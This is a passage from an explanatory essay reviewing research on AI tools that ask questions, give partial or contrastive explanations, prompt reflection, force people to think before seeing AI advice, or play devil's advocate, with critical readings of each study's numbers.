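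The AI in this experiment was never wrong, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 100%. The group that saw its explanations did worse on flawed statements than the group that got questions, so some people who saw explanations must have rejected correct advice. Part of the advantage of questions may therefore come from people's unwillingness to follow explanations. The experiment also can't show what happens when the AI makes a mistake. An AI that misclassified a sound argument would ask a sceptical question about it, and if people respond to questions more readily than to explanations, that question could mislead them more than a wrong explanation would.

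The questions also came close to giving the answer away. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, reproduces one of them. The statement was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was eventually repealed. The AI asked whether the failure of one bill means that other government actions would fail too. The only sensible answer is no. The AI had already found the faulty step, from one bill to all government action, and had worded the question so that the fault was easy to see. Asking "What would have to be true for this conclusion to follow?" would have left the participant much more to do.

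But participants in the explanation group got the answer too, so an obvious answer does not explain why questions beat explanations. Questions may have done better because people thought harder when they had to reply, or because explanations made people resent an AI for telling them what to think about a divisive issue. Repeating the experiment with arguments on subjects people don't care about would help to separate these accounts, because they would have little reason to resent being told what to think.

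The example also has a false premise, that the bill was repealed. Parliament had passed it as the Equality Act 2010, which was still in force when the experiment took place. The AI's question doesn't point out this error and even rewords it, describing the bill as one that "did not lead to equality of opportunity". A participant could answer the question perfectly and still believe that the law had been repealed. Danry and colleagues were testing logical validity, so the false premise doesn't count against their result. But anyone who uses such a system to judge news also needs to know whether the facts are right, and a guiding question about one part of an argument draws attention away from the other parts.

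The gain that Danry and colleagues report is for flawed statements, so interpreting it requires knowing how people judged the valid ones. Suppose the figures for the Counter-Strike argument held for all flawed statements, so that questions cut the share people accepted from 50% to 30%. Suppose also that people without help accepted 80% of valid statements. If they still accepted 80% with the questions, sensitivity (d′) would rise from 0.84 to 1.37, a considerable improvement in telling good arguments from bad. If they accepted only 62%, d′ would be 0.83, and the questions would merely have made people stricter. The second outcome is a real possibility, because people may take the question "does it follow?" as a hint that it doesn't.

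### Explanations that leave work to the reader

Danry and colleagues compared questions with ordinary explanations, and later work has improved the explanations. *Contrastive explanations*, for instance, start from the mistake a person is likely to make. In the phone-ban case, an AI might write, "You may think the ban raised the results because they rose after it. But they rose just as much at the school down the road, which allowed phones." In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI generates these by predicting a likely human answer and showing how its own reasoning differs. Compared with the usual one-sided explanations, they significantly improved people's decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate.

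Here, people learned from an explanation that contained no questions. This complicates the case for questions, because advocates of asking often assume that people learn nothing from being given an answer. Like good questions, contrastive explanations may help because they address a specific gap in a person's thinking.

Another option is to give only part of an explanation. De Jong, Paananen and Tag (2025) tested this with people who used AI suggestions to find the shortest path through a network and to correct spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. The results varied with the difficulty of the task and with how much people enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. Both tasks are easier to check than most news claims. A person can add up the lengths along a path, but no similar check settles whether a phone ban raised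 grades.

Other researchers use questions to teach people as well as to help them make a single judgement. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) is one example, and a later section covers how such a tutor chooses what to ask.

### When direct suggestions give better results

Designers of tutoring software have long argued about how much help to give. In 2007, Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called this problem the assistance dilemma. Giving learners information keeps them from getting stuck but also means they don't have to generate it themselves, and neither giving nor withholding it is best in every situation.

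In *LLM Support for Mathematical Problem Posing*, Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026) compared the two policies using the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in 2024). Twenty graduate students in computing wrote maths problems about simple situations, such as nine friends shaking hands at a party. The model assessed each problem and gave either Socratic help, which was two guiding questions with no suggested wording, or direct help, which was two alternative versions of the problem. The student then revised the problem. Every student tried both kinds of help, in an order that the researchers varied.

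A rater who didn't know which help a student had received scored each problem from 0 to 8 for correctness, clarity, difficulty and originality.

| | Direct help | Socratic help |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before revision | 2.13 | 2.00 |
| Average score after revision | 4.08 | 2.72 |
| Average gain | 1.95 | 0.72 |
| Students who gained more with this help | 14 | 5 |

One student gained equally from both. The 1.23-point difference was statistically significant, although with so few students the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. When Sharmin and colleagues looked at the four qualities separately, direct help had a clear advantage in clarity and originality. The differences in correctness and difficulty also favoured direct help, but they could have been due to chance.

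Students with direct help were given finished alternatives, so some of their gain may be GPT-4o's work. Sharmin and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that the originality in a finished problem may not be the student's. Scoring GPT-4o's alternatives on their own would have provided a deference baseline, the score students would get by simply accepting what GPT-4o gave them.

The experiment measured only how students performed with help. None of them wrote a further problem without it, so the students who struggled with questions may have learned more from them. Educational psychologists have often found that conditions which improve performance during practice do not improve it later. The experiment also used a minimal form of Socratic help, in which students read two questions and then revised, with no chance to answer and get a follow-up based on their answers.

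These students were writing problems, so the findings apply to judging claims only by analogy. Someone writing a problem can use a suggested sentence directly, but someone judging a claim has only a verdict to copy.

### Evidence without a verdict

An AI can also give people evidence without asking questions, and leave the verdict to them. *Can This New Way to Fight Misinformation Work?*, from the Smith School of Business in Canada, describes a test of this approach by the school's Abayomi Baiyere and three colleagues at Copenhagen Business School. More than 1,000 participants judged 22 news claims, some true and some false. Some participants had no help, while others got evidence from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, that was relevant to the claim but didn't state whether it was true. Baiyere and colleagues call this "discursive evidence".

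People who got clear and relevant evidence were about six to seven percentage points better at telling true claims from false ones. If those points refer to the share of claims judged correctly, people got about one and a half more claims right out of 22. The improvement held for politically charged claims that went against people's prior beliefs. Irrelevant or weakly related evidence made people more doubtful instead. An AI that retrieves evidence automatically could therefore lower people's trust in true claims if its search returns loosely related pages.

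The researchers also tried to put people in a critical frame of mind by first having them unscramble words related to truth and deception. After this exercise, even lower-quality evidence that a computer had selected became much more effective. The published account is inconsistent about what caused the improvement. It first credits helpful evidence, then says that neither high-quality evidence nor the word exercise was enough on its own. Psychologists have also struggled to reproduce many effects of word puzzles on later thinking, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone builds the exercise into a news site.

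The experiment, as Smith School of Business describes it, compared giving people evidence with giving them no help. It therefore doesn't test the school's suggestion that telling people what is false may work less well than helping them figure it out. To test that, researchers would have to give some participants PolitiFact's verdicts, and those participants might well have scored higher than the ones given evidence. The evidence was also not neutral, because PolitiFact's staff gather material to reach a verdict and someone then selected the helpful parts. For example, a reader who sees only that results rose equally at schools without a phone ban hardly needs to be told the verdict on the ban.

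When an AI gives a verdict, people can also use evidence to check it. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants see a claim, the AI's verdict, its level of certainty and, in some groups, an explanation, and they decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The explanation either lists the evidence that most influenced the verdict or describes how pieces of evidence agree and conflict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people reported using the AI's explanations for 55.5% of their decisions when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Some participants noticed errors in the AI's logic when the explanation didn't match the evidence, so a wrong explanation helped them only because they had evidence to compare it with. Others found that explanations of conflicting evidence made the AI look confused.

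### A browser extension that asks questions

In most of these experiments, people had little to do except think about the claims they were shown. Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025), in *Iffy-Or-Not*, studied AI help in a setting closer to ordinary reading. Their browser extension scans a web page and highlights passages that contain any of five common fallacies, such as attacking the person or appealing to popularity. For each highlighted passage, it suggests search queries, summarises relevant information from the web, and poses questions under the label "Food for Thought". Lim and colleagues designed it to avoid verdicts on whether a passage is true, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

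Highlighting a fallacy is still a verdict on the argument, and the extension's verdicts were often wrong. Its language model, a small version of Meta's Llama 3, classified about 84% of test passages correctly, but it confused or missed appeals to popularity 27% of the time. The test passages were also easier to classify than real forum posts, because the fallacies came from student quiz sites and the passages without fallacies were plain scientific facts. Current models would probably do better, but a reader still has to ask whether the highlighted passage is the weak part of the argument.

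The study's 18 participants each read two Reddit discussions, one with the extension and one without. In each, they picked the two passages they found most dubious and wrote a message to inform later readers. With the extension, they started more searches (4.1 on average, against 2.9) and looked at more results. They reported a slightly lower workload, but the difference wasn't significant. They were equally satisfied with their messages either way, and Lim and colleagues saw no difference in the messages' approach or level of detail. The study didn't measure whether people picked the right passages or judged them correctly. Its evidence for better thinking is that people searched more and many described themselves as more critical.

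Lim and colleagues also report that users became more cynical about the comments they read. Three of the 18 participants said they had fallen for the "fallacy fallacy", treating a claim as false because the argument for it is bad. Another worried about the opposite error, that readers would focus on the highlights and assume everything else was accurate. In both cases, readers would be using the extension's highlights to judge what is true, which Lim and colleagues had tried to prevent.

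Some participants disliked the whole idea. One saw forums as places for opinions and asked why anyone would need software to check a remark like "I like orange shoes". Another, who wanted fewer questions in life and described always looking for shortcuts and simple answers, said, "Just freaking solve it." Seven participants supported making the extension public, three said they wouldn't use it, and the other eight said it would depend on the setting. Several of them thought it could be useful for news, politics or academic articles.

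People with a lower need for cognition used the extension's features more. Lim and colleagues suggest that the extension most helps the people least inclined to think hard. That is encouraging if true, because these people may be more vulnerable to misinformation. But clicks measure only how much people used the extension, and a reader who relies on its suggested queries may be saving effort instead of thinking more.

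### When asking is worth the effort

Questions are most likely to help when people have the knowledge they need but haven't applied it. Most people know that one violent player doesn't prove anything about all players, so a reader of the Counter-Strike argument needs only a reminder to apply that knowledge. This makes the gain that Danry and colleagues found plausible. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's case for explaining first applies when the claim depends on something the reader has never learned, such as how much exam results vary from year to year.

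Guiding questions may also work better than a verdict when people would reject a correct verdict. But this advantage is persuasive, and an AI that is wrong about the claim would have it too. A designer who relies on it has to be confident that the AI has found a real weakness. That confidence would also justify giving a direct answer to readers willing to accept one.

The strongest argument for having AI ask questions is that people will apply what they learn to other claims, but experiments with AI have given this little support so far. The clearest gain in people's own skills came from contrastive explanations. Designers who choose questions to help people learn are therefore relying mainly on research about self-explanation and tutoring.

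The drawbacks of guiding questions are easier to measure. In the study by Sharmin and colleagues, students spent about twice as long revising with Socratic help as with direct help (the uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3.3 times as long). They also rated direct help as more practical. One student said that the questions "made me think more" but that direct feedback was easier to act on. If questions also doubled the time it takes to check headlines, the extra time might be reasonable for a student learning to read the news or for someone deciding how to vote.

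An AI can switch between methods during a conversation. With the phone ban, it could first ask what the reader would expect at nearby schools without a ban if the ban had caused the rise in results. The reader can work out unaided that results there should have risen less. The AI can then supply the actual figures, which the reader could not have guessed, and explain the comparison if the reader still doesn't see why it matters.

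## Prompts to pause and reflect on one's own thinking

Unlike guiding questions, metacognitive prompts don't require the AI to find the weak point in a claim, so they are useful for claims on which an AI is unreliable. They also save work, since a designer can write a handful and reuse them. But an AI without its own assessment of the claim can't evaluate the person's reply.

*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) includes instructions for an AI tutor to ask a student one metacognitive question and take the answer at face value. The tutor may not call the answer right or wrong, or even point out that it is thin, because that "teaches them that reflecting is a test". A student can therefore finish the exchange by typing a few careless words.

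### Kinds of prompt and choices of design

Suppose an article reports that people who eat breakfast weigh less than people who skip it, and concludes that eating breakfast keeps weight down. The table lists four kinds of prompt an AI could use.

| Kind | Usual moment | Example | What the reader might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Before reading | "What would you need to see to believe this?" | A comparison of otherwise similar people would be more convincing |
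| Monitoring | While reading | "Is there anything here you don't fully understand?" | They skimmed past the words "associated with" |
| Evaluating | After forming a view | "What is your view based on?" | It is based on the headline alone |
| Considering other perspectives | When the reader has looked at one side only | "How might someone who disagrees see this?" | People who eat breakfast may also exercise more |

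Designers can word the prompt the same way for every claim or tailor it to each one. Tailored wording is easier to act on, but it makes the prompt more like a guiding question. For example, "Have you thought about how else breakfast eaters might differ?" more or less reveals the flaw, so the AI has to be right that there is one.

The timing of even a generic prompt can reveal the AI's assessment. If an AI asks "Are you sure?" only when it has detected a mistake, users will soon learn that the question means "You're wrong." Designers who want to leave the judgement to users can have prompts appear at fixed points or in response to something a user does, such as making a second search on the same side of an issue.

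Designers also have to choose how often to interrupt and whether to require a reply. Readers can easily ignore an optional prompt, but if a reply is required, those who want to move on may answer without thinking.

### From classrooms to AI search

Much of the evidence for metacognitive prompts comes from education. In 2022, Lin Guo pooled experiments on prompts in computer-based learning and found that they raised learning outcomes by about 0.4 standard deviations, which would put the average prompted student ahead of about 66% of unprompted students. The prompts had a slightly larger effect, about 0.5 standard deviations, on how much students planned and monitored their own learning. But as with self-explanation, the students were usually learning correct material, so the result shows little about how prompts affect people's judgement of doubtful claims.

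In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) tried such prompts with 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin. The students had up to 25 minutes to research how advances in AI are affecting education, using the AI search tool Perplexity, and to take notes for an imaginary essay. Half of them also saw prompts beside their notes. The instructions described these prompts as system-generated, but a researcher watching over Zoom sent them by hand, following set rules.

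At the start, a prompt told students to think about the qualities they wanted in Perplexity's responses. After a response appeared, another asked whether anything in it was unexpected. When students stopped scrolling or typing, a prompt asked whether there was anything they did not fully understand. Students who kept to a single viewpoint were asked, "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" The last prompt asked for a summary of the main points. The researcher left at least two to three minutes between prompts and did not insist on a reply.

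The table shows what students did. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the prompts had no effect.

| | With prompts | Without prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics searched | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.006 |
| Queries | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.053 |
| Queries that tested or challenged an idea | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Students who pursued an idea with follow-up queries | 80% | 50% | 0.047 |
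| Students who used the sources behind an answer | 75% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Students who added thoughts of their own to their notes | 55% | 35% | 0.11 |

All six differences favour the prompts, but only two meet the usual standard of p below 0.05. One of those, 80% versus 50%, compares 16 of 20 students with 10 of 20, and the standard correction for small samples raises its p-value to about 0.10. Singh and colleagues also didn't measure whether the students' notes were accurate, or whether they could tell Perplexity's good answers from its bad ones. Searching more topics doesn't show that a student questioned what they read.

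In the interviews, the question about missing perspectives was the most popular prompt. It led one student to realise that their notes listed only benefits of AI, because Perplexity had given only benefits. Without prompts, six of the 20 students stopped within ten minutes, and several said the first answer had seemed enough. Only one student with prompts stopped that early.

The prompts helped students less if they were already confident in their knowledge or had decided that Perplexity could only give repetitive answers. Singh and colleagues attribute this to limited metacognitive flexibility, the ability to change strategy when the current one isn't working. A more flexible student who got repetitive answers might have reworded the query. But the researchers inferred this from the interviews and did not measure flexibility. Some of the students may also have been right about Perplexity's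 limits.

The study also shows how hard it is to time prompts well. When students paused, the researcher sent them the question about understanding, which was the prompt they most often didn't remember seeing. They may have been pausing to think. Singh and colleagues suggest prompting people while the AI is still generating its answer, or just before they type a new query.

A much larger trial tested planning prompts for writing rather than for judging claims. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write business briefs with a chatbot. For about half of them, the first request opened panels tailored to the task, with questions about who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, followed by help breaking the work into parts. This group's briefs scored 0.29 standard deviations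 higher than those of the other participants. However, the group took about 28 minutes instead of 16, found the work more demanding and rated the AI as less helpful.

The higher scores may reflect better instructions to the chatbot as well as better thinking. The system passed people's choices in the panels on to the chatbot, which could have used them to write a better draft. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same people kept an advantage of 0.21 when they wrote a second brief without the panels.

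### Critiques attached to AI suggestions

The panels helped people plan before the AI had written anything, but an AI can also prompt people to reflect on a suggestion it has just made. In *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot*, Sarkar, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a spreadsheet tool around Sarkar's idea of AI as a provocateur. The tool suggests criteria for drawing up a shortlist, each with a "provocation", a critique of at most two sentences that points out a limitation or an alternative. For example, if the AI suggests ranking charities by the size of the grant they want, the provocation might be that a bigger grant doesn't guarantee a bigger impact.

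Like purely metacognitive prompts, provocations are meant to make people examine their own choices, but they also require the AI to find something worth criticising.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with 24 people, half with provocations and half without. Some shortlisted charities for grants, and others chose films for a family night of bad movies. All thought aloud as they worked. The findings in favour of provocations are qualitative and come from these comments and from interviews. One participant had not considered that a new charity has had no time to build a track record. Another noticed that the spreadsheet lacked columns they would need.

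The numerical comparisons do not confirm that provocations made people think more. People given provocations produced more varied shortlists and voiced more reflections, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Overall scores for self-reported reflection and trust did not differ significantly either. With 12 people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

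Four questionnaire items differed significantly between the groups, but none of these differences suggests more critical thinking among people who saw provocations. They agreed less strongly with two statements about needing to understand the data, and more strongly that the system "provides security". They were also less likely to agree that they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong, averaging 3.1 out of 5 against 4.1 for the others. Drosos and colleagues take this last result as a sign that people may over-rely on the provocations themselves. A user who sees a critique beside every suggestion might reasonably assume that the suggestions have already been checked. But the questionnaires had dozens of items, so a few would be expected to differ by chance.

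### Making people think before they see the AI's answer

Some designers change the order of events to give people a reason or an opportunity to think, instead of asking them to reflect. A cognitive forcing function is a step added at the moment of decision to interrupt quick, habitual reasoning. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

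*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people pause before accepting an AI's suggestion, with 199 participants recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and a quarter of its suggestions were wrong. In one version, participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these versions with two designs that showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and with having no AI help.

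The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people with no AI did much better on the same meals. Many participants who followed the AI must therefore have been able to find the right ingredient.

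Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy. People scored 57%, far below the 75% they would have scored by always copying the AI (the deference baseline). Since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, the averages imply that when it was right, people were correct about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% with forcing. Forcing seems to have made people resist good advice as well as bad. It therefore suits decisions in which following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than waiting.

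Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing helped people find the right ingredient to replace, whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking. On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoyed such thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") clearly improved, from 2% correct to 11%. The others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Designs that prompt people to think may therefore give the most help to those who already enjoy it.

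Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the other designs. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences were not significant. Comparing individuals gives stronger evidence of a conflict between comfort and accuracy, because people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose the design users said they preferred could easily pick the one that made them most likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

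Later experiments with language models have been less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 people use AI-generated text to write answers to questions about company policy, based on a reference document. Some of the AI's text contained invented information. The forcing steps, which encouraged people to work from the document before relying on the AI, improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented information. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to the end, even when the two conflicted. Writing a paragraph makes this possible, unlike choosing an ingredient, where people have to decide between their own answer and the AI's.

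In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) made people answer a question before they could continue. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of its plan, by choosing from a list or writing their own answer. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

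The group asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group asked "what if" missed the most. Only these two groups differed significantly in overreliance, and no group did significantly better than the people who clicked "Proceed". Participants still found the "what if" question more helpful.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the raw results, and the two can't both be right as published. In the adjusted analysis, the assumptions group is the least accurate, and people do better on the tasks with errors, although they did worse on them in the raw results. Both reversals would follow if the analysis had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, in which case its results would favour the question about assumptions.

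### One-line reminders about accuracy

The simplest prompt of this kind is a single question that reminds people to think about accuracy. Gordon Pennycook, David Rand and their colleagues developed it for social media, where they think people often share false news that they could have recognized as doubtful if they had thought about its accuracy. In an experiment published in 2020, people rated the accuracy of one unrelated headline and then said which headlines about COVID-19 they would share. The gap between their willingness to share true and false headlines was nearly three times as large as for people who hadn't done the rating.

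Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021. They found no significant effect with 701 participants, but found a small one after recruiting more, for a total of 1,583. The standardised gap between true and false headlines was 0.14 with the reminder and 0.10 without it.

Part of the dispute is about how to describe the effect. People in these experiments are almost as willing to share false headlines as true ones, so even a small improvement can triple the gap between the two. In 2022, Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants, and found that reminders reduced people's intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group. At that rate, someone who would have shared 40 out of 100 false headlines would share 36 after a reminder. The effect is modest, but a platform could show the reminder to millions of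 people at almost no cost.

The two sides also disagree about whom the reminders affect. Steve Rathje and colleagues argued that the reminders have little or no effect on American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand found no robust difference by ideology, but found larger effects among people who were older, more reflective and more attentive.

Pennycook and his colleagues have also tested the idea outside the laboratory. They sent private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to unreliable sites, asking them to rate the accuracy of one headline. Over the following day, the users shared news from slightly more reliable sources. This shows that reminders can affect real behaviour, although the study measured what people shared rather than what they believed. A person who shares fewer false stories after a reminder may be using an ability they already had rather than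 getting better at recognising false stories.

### Do people reflect, and does it help?

These prompts work as intended only if people take them seriously, and some don't. When the last prompt in the Perplexity study asked for a summary, one student had Perplexity write it and then summarised the result. Others ignored prompts that arrived mid-thought. In the trial by Kewenig and colleagues, 37% of the people who had used the planning panels pasted the instructions for their next task straight into the chatbot, only slightly fewer than the 44% in the other group. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, so their results cover only people who paid at least some attention to the pictures.

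People may also stop paying attention as the prompts become familiar. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, expects users to learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, much as they dismiss security warnings. This prediction is based on research into warnings, and most experiments on AI prompts last a single session. In an early sign of the problem, one participant in the provocations study described being "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it". Pennycook and Rand found no significant decline in a reminder's effect from one headline to the next, but they tested this within one sitting, so the result is weak evidence about people who see the same reminder every day for a year.

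Varying the wording of the prompts might slow this down. Singh and colleagues wrote two or three versions of most of their prompts for that reason. An AI could also save its prompts for decisions that matter, since participants in the provocations study said they would pay more attention when a lot was at stake and less when they were in a hurry.

Even sincere reflection improves a judgement only if the person knows something useful about the subject. In the meal experiment, participants often did, as their scores without AI show. De Jong describes a similar pattern in his earlier work with partial explanations, where people engaged with the task when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. Prompts are therefore likely to help people least when they know little about the subject, which is also when they are least able to spot an AI's mistakes.

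Reflection can also lead people to worse judgments. A reader who believes the breakfast article may respond to "What is your view based on?" by thinking of more reasons to believe it. Another may take the question as a sign that something is wrong and reject a well-supported claim. A study can distinguish these effects from better reasoning only if it tests people on both true and false claims, which neither the Perplexity study nor the provocations study did.

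## Arguing the other side

Reflection can leave people with more reasons for what they already believe, so some methods introduce reasons for the other side. People can make the opposing case themselves, perhaps after a prompt from an AI, or someone else can make it for them. *Known Unknowns* (2015), a paper on confidence, lists both approaches as ways to reduce overconfidence, either by prompting people to consider the alternative or by giving one team member the job of arguing for it.

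People who must think of their own objections need to know something about the subject, as they do with reflection prompts. An objection from someone else can include a fact they had never heard, but they can dismiss it.

### Considering the opposite

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study it agreed with more convincing and reported holding its original view more strongly afterwards, because people looked harder for flaws in the study they disliked.

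Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested ways to reduce bias in two experiments with 150 participants in total. In one, they told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. Considering the opposite reduced bias more, and it did so again in the other experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. Materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious also worked better than the request to be fair, because people who already think they are being fair have no reason to change anything when asked to be fair.

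Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, studied people's confidence in their answers to questions with two options. In their first experiment, participants listed reasons for and against each option before choosing, and their confidence then matched their accuracy better. In the second, participants chose an answer first. Writing a reason for it made no difference, but writing a reason against it brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. People seem to think of supporting reasons without being prompted. The improvement was in calibration, which can get better without people getting more answers right.

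Experts can benefit too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts were less affected by anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on people's estimates, when they listed arguments against the number. But in *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), lawyers who listed reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case were no better calibrated than other lawyers. Perhaps they had already thought about what could go wrong, since preparing for the other side's arguments is part of their job.

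Asking people for too many objections can backfire. In 2002, Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to think of other ways a historical event could have turned out. Those who had to think of ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely, apparently because they struggled and concluded that there were few alternatives. An AI that asks people to argue the other side should therefore ask for one or two objections.

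### Sincere and role-played dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth thinks that sincere critics make other people think, but that people playing a part do not. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she tells how the Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and dropped the traditional post in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from a sincere critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud.

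Nemeth bases this on two experiments. In the first, groups of four sat at computers separated by partitions and discussed how much compensation an injured person should get. Every participant favoured a low amount. The researchers had prepared the messages that each participant saw from the others. In some groups, one member's messages argued for a high amount. These arguments were always the same, but some participants believed they were the member's own opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate.

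Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or didn't know either way. After discussing a management problem, they proposed as many solutions as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones. Results did not differ among the three kinds of devil's advocate. Even an advocate known to believe the argument had less effect than someone who made the same argument without being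 asked.

Neither experiment shows that sincere dissent made anyone's judgement more accurate, because a compensation award has no agreed right answer and a long list of solutions may not contain a good one. Role-played dissent may also be better than none. In 1990, Charles Schwenk pooled experiments on business decisions and found that people who read a devil's advocate's critique of an expert's plan did better than people who read only the plan.

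### Can an AI dissent sincerely?

Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot change the role-player's mind. She says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". She also thinks that a sincere dissenter shows courage, which makes others consider that they might be wrong.

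By these standards, an AI instructed to object is playing a role. Its side is fixed before the conversation starts, and no reply will change it. It might happen to rate the objection as correct, but Nemeth and her colleagues found that an advocate's real belief made no difference once people knew the role had been assigned.

An AI could come closer to sincere dissent by objecting only when it disagrees with the person, and by dropping the objection when the person answers it well. But each objection would then tell the person that the AI thinks they are wrong, just as "Are you sure?" does when it appears only after mistakes. Designers therefore have to choose between objections that people can dismiss as an exercise and objections that give away the AI's answer. The AI shows no courage in either case, because it has nothing to lose. That is also its main advantage over a human objector, who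 risks becoming unpopular by continuing to object.

### The hidden-profile experiment

The strongest evidence that an AI can improve a group's decision without knowing the answer comes from a task called a hidden profile. Each member has only some of the relevant facts, and the facts that identify the best option are spread across the group. Groups often fail because they spend their time discussing what everyone already knows.

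In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three strangers used an online chat to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ten ratings, and the best candidate had the most ratings of "exceptional". All three members of a group saw four of each candidate's ratings, and each member privately saw two more. The table shows the number of exceptional ratings.

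| Who could see the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 1 only | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Participant 2 only | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Participant 3 only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Participant 1 therefore starts out favouring A, by three exceptional ratings to C's two. By the same count, Participant 2 favours B and Participant 3 favours C. A is the right choice, but Participants 2 and 3 can only discover this if the group members share their private ratings.

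A third of the groups had no AI. In another third, an AI posted messages to the whole group, and in the rest it wrote to each member privately. It could do three things: summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member to contribute, or play devil's advocate. A trigger rule decided when it did so:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks for new messages. If there are any, an evaluator model (OpenAI's GPT-5) scores each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
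2. The system takes the intervention with the highest score. If the score is 70 or less, it does nothing.
3. If the score is above 70, GPT-5 writes a message of fewer than 75 words.
4. If someone has posted in the meantime, the system discards the message and starts again. Otherwise it sends it.

The evaluator's instructions described 60–70 as a moderate need and 80–100 as a strong one, so the rule was meant to let through only the most useful messages. The score for devil's advocacy went up when people agreed quickly without raising objections. It went down if they were already disagreeing, had no proposal yet, or had recently received such a message. When the AI did play devil's advocate, it named the group's favourite, picked a rival and gave reasons for choosing it. It was instructed not to invent ratings.

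All three members chose A in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (32.6%) and in 26 of the 46 groups with each version of the AI (56.5%). The difference between groups with and without AI is statistically significant, but its true size is uncertain. The AI did not have the candidates' ratings, so people could not have raised their scores by copying a ready-made answer from it.

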